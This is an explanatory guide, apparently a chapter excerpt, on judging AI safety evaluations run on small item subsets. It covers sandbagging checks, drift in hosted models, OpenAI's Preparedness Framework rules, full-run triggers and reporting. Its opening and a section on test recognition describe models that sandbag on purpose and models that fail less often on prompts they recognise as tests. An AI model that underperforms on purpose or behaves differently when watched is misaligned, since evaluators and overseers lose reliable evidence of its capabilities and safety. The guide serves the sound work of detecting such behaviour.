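Very short tests may not support the first check. It worked about equally well with 100 items, but the researchers didn't try it with 10 or 25. Adaptive tests are a particular problem because they select items that the model has about a 50% chance of passing. If every item has exactly that chance, all patterns of answers are equally likely, so none can look unusual. An evaluator who wants to use the check should add some items that are clearly easy or hard for the model.

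The experiment used models prompted to sandbag, and the researchers acknowledge that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch. They also didn't test models trained specifically to evade the checks.

The same study describes a check for hosted models, which a provider can change without changing the name. The evaluator saves the model's answers to a set of items and later compares them with new answers. One hosted model's results differed from its own results of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% the researchers expected from repeated runs. A team that sees a sudden change in a hosted model's failure rate should check whether the service has changed before attributing the difference to its own prompt or settings.

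### Models that recognize a test

In those experiments, the instructions stated that the model was being evaluated. A model may also infer this from a prompt, and a short fixed test makes that easier because it repeats the same requests in the same format. If the items have leaked, the model may have seen them in training with a description of the benchmark.

OpenAI treats this ability as part of the risk that people could lose control of a model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, ranks models in three tiers for this risk. A first-tier model can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. A second-tier model can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. The tiers define levels of concern, not how often current models behave this way.

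Researchers are still studying when models subvert their controls. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the testing organization Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages this behavior and whether evaluations themselves can provoke it.

Comparing a subset with the full suite would not reveal the problem. Suppose a model fails 1% of the prompts that it recognizes as tests and 6% of all others. If it recognizes 80% of the subset and 60% of the full suite, it will fail 2% of the subset and 3% of the full suite. If it recognizes every item in both, it will fail 1% of each, but it would still fail 6% of similar requests in ordinary use.

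An evaluator can look for such a gap by putting some test requests into realistic conversations and comparing the failure rates. The new setting may also make a request easier or harder to refuse, so a difference alone doesn't prove that the model recognized the test. If the model writes out its reasoning, the evaluator can search it for remarks about being tested.

### What a quick result may decide at OpenAI

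OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides tests for dangerous capabilities into two kinds. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score that suggests the model may have the capability. *Deep dives* provide further evidence, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organizations. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI needs automated tests because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

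Before deploying any model covered by the framework, OpenAI runs the whole suite of scalable evaluations on it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model doesn't have the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive or conclude that the model needs stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

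Automated results can therefore be enough for a decision, but a "scalable" evaluation isn't necessarily a small one. These rules let the group stop after running the complete automated suite. They don't mention running only a selection of its items, so an evaluator can't cite them to support clearing a model on 25 items.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states explicitly that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, but can't establish that it has. The reverse holds for refusals, where a small subset can provide enough evidence to reject a model but not to clear it.

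This is because the items test different things. A model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to help much with a biological weapon, but a model that answers them may lack other necessary skills. A working weapon recipe, by contrast, is harmful in itself.

A low score rules out a capability only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest available settings and tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be hiding an ability, OpenAI can either find a way to bring it out or assume a cautious upper bound.

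In 2026, OpenAI treated preliminary tests of its model Astra as enough to justify precautions, but not a final classification. After those tests, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels of concern. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before concluding, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the Critical threshold.

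Another of OpenAI's rules would be risky to copy for refusals. Fine-tuned or quantized versions of a model that hasn't reached the High capability level ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a large gain in capability. That is reasonable for capabilities, which quantization is unlikely to increase, but Kadadekar found that quantization can greatly reduce refusals. A team that tests refusals should therefore treat a quantized version as a new model.

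OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and release to outsiders), with a safety review before a model can advance. Under such a system, approving a model for internal use is also a kind of sign-off, so developers should not base it on a small subset alone.

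### What the subset may decide alone

A subset result is enough when a mistake would be easy to correct later or when the failures it found already settle the question.

| Decision | Is the subset enough? |
|---|---|
| Which checkpoints to examine further | Yes, if they differ by more than the smallest gap the subset can reliably detect |
| Whether to pause training and investigate | Yes, after a person has read the new failures |
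| Whether to reject a model | Yes, if a person confirms an answer that the rules forbid, or enough failures to exceed the full suite's limit |
| Whether a change made the model safer | Only with fresh random items and a large enough difference |
| Whether to release a model, inside or outside the company | No |

The team should write these rules down before the first run. Otherwise, it will be tempted to treat a good result as decisive and dismiss a bad one as noise.

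### When to run the full suite

Any of these five events should trigger a full run:

1. *The result is close to a limit.* A simple rule is to add two standard errors to the failure rate on the random items and run the full suite if the sum exceeds the limit. With 400 random items and a limit of 5%, 12 failures give 3.0% + 1.7% = 4.7%, which is below the limit. With 14 failures, the sum is 3.5% + 1.8% = 5.3%, so the evaluator runs the full suite. For very low limits, where this approximation fails, the evaluator should use the zero-failure bound or an exact interval.
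2. *The model is outside the range of the reference models.* It may be safer or less safe than all of them, agree with them unusually rarely, or have an implausible pattern of answers. An estimate that depends on the reference models may then be badly wrong.
3. *The scorer has changed.* This includes a new rubric, a new version of a commercial judge and a different limit on answer length. If only the judge or rubric has changed, the evaluator can rescore the saved answers from the last full run. A new length limit requires new answers.
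4. *The system is of a new kind.* Examples are a chat model that gains tools or long-term memory, a new language, and a version that customers can fine-tune. OpenAI similarly requires its dangerous-capability tests after a significant change in deployment conditions that makes earlier reports no longer apply. If the old suite has no items for the new features, the evaluator has to add some, because even a full run would miss them.
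5. *The team wants to release the model.* The full run should use the exact version that users will get, with the same quantization, standing instructions and safeguards. A result from an earlier checkpoint doesn't count.

The team should also watch for slow drift. If the failure rate rises by 0.5 points at each of ten checkpoints, no single step is large enough for a small subset to detect, but the total is 5 points. The team should compare each checkpoint with both the previous checkpoint and the last one tested on the full suite. A scheduled full run, for example after every tenth checkpoint, also catches failures on items outside the subset.

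Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each unchanged checkpoint has a 2.5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the checkpoints are independent, 20 of them have a 40% chance of producing at least one. When an alarm comes from an unexpected rise but the result is still far below any limit, the evaluator can test a few hundred new random items before running the full suite. This check shouldn't replace a full run before release.

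Full runs will account for most of the answers the team has to generate, even under this plan. Suppose the suite has 10,000 items and the team tests 20 checkpoints on a subset of 400. The subset runs take 8,000 answers. Full runs at the start, after one alarm and before release take another 30,000, for a total of 38,000, compared with 200,000 if the team ran the full suite on every checkpoint. Cutting the subset from 400 items to 50 would save only 7,000 more answers, so a team that already does the full runs gains little from a very small subset.

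### When to redraw the items or refit the model

Each full run also tests the subset, so the evaluator should record the subset's estimate before seeing the full result and keep a list of the differences. An unbiased method would produce five estimates in a row that are all too low or all too high only about 6% of the time, so such a streak suggests that the method is biased.

*Redrawing*, or replacing the items, makes sense when the working subset gives a much lower failure rate than the reserve, when items have leaked, or when nearly every new model passes all of them. A subset with no failures can still reveal a decline, but it can't measure further improvement. The evaluator should again draw the random part from the whole suite.

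*Refitting* keeps the items but updates the IRT model or the formula that estimates the full score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. It makes sense to refit after running several models of a new generation on the full suite. The evaluator should then repeat the held-out test on the newest models, because adding them to the reference group doesn't guarantee better estimates.

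Both changes make new results incomparable with earlier ones, so the evaluator needs results from both the old and new methods for at least one checkpoint. Suppose checkpoint 20 has a failure rate of 4% on the old items and 7% on the new ones. If checkpoint 21 has a failure rate of 6% on the new items, a chart that joined the two series would show a rise from 4% to 6%, even though the comparable results, 7% and 6%, suggest a slight improvement.

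### What to report

Readers can't judge a subset result from the failure rate alone. They also need to know how many checkpoints the team compared, because 1% for the best of 100 checkpoints means much less than 1% for the only one tested. A constructed report might contain these entries:

| What to disclose | Constructed entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Checkpoint 14 goes on to the full suite; no release decision |
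| System tested | Checkpoint 14, 8-bit version, standard instructions, one answer per item at the temperature users get |
| Items | 400 drawn at random from 4,000, equally from eight categories; 60 informative items reported separately |
| Previous use | The same 400 items for 20 checkpoints; developers read the failed answers |
| Working result | 12 failures in 400 (3.0%), the lowest of the 20 checkpoints |
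| Result on a fresh draw | 19 failures in 400 (4.8%), 95% interval 3.1% to 7.3%; results for each category attached |
| Scorer | Judge version and full rubric; error rates from human labels, with intervals |
| Missing results | 3 cut-off answers, all rerun; 2 answers without a label, both read by a person |
| Accuracy of the subset | Average error of 1.5 points and largest error of 4 points on the 15 newest reference models |
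| Exposure | Items never published; sent to one outside company for scoring |
| Last full run | Checkpoint 10, where the subset's failure rate was 0.8 points too low |
| Information withheld | The text of the items, to prevent leaks |

The fresh draw matters most in this example. The working result is comfortably below a 5% limit, but the interval from the fresh draw extends well above it.

Keeping the items private makes it harder for others to check the result. The evaluator can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the item list before the first run. A hash is a short code that changes if the list changes, so an auditor with access to the items can later confirm that the evaluator didn't swap them after seeing the results.

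A report by an outside tester should also explain who controlled the evidence. Infobae reports that Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI's models, while OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence becomes public. Readers need to know which models, periods and questions the agreement covered, and whether the developer removed anything.
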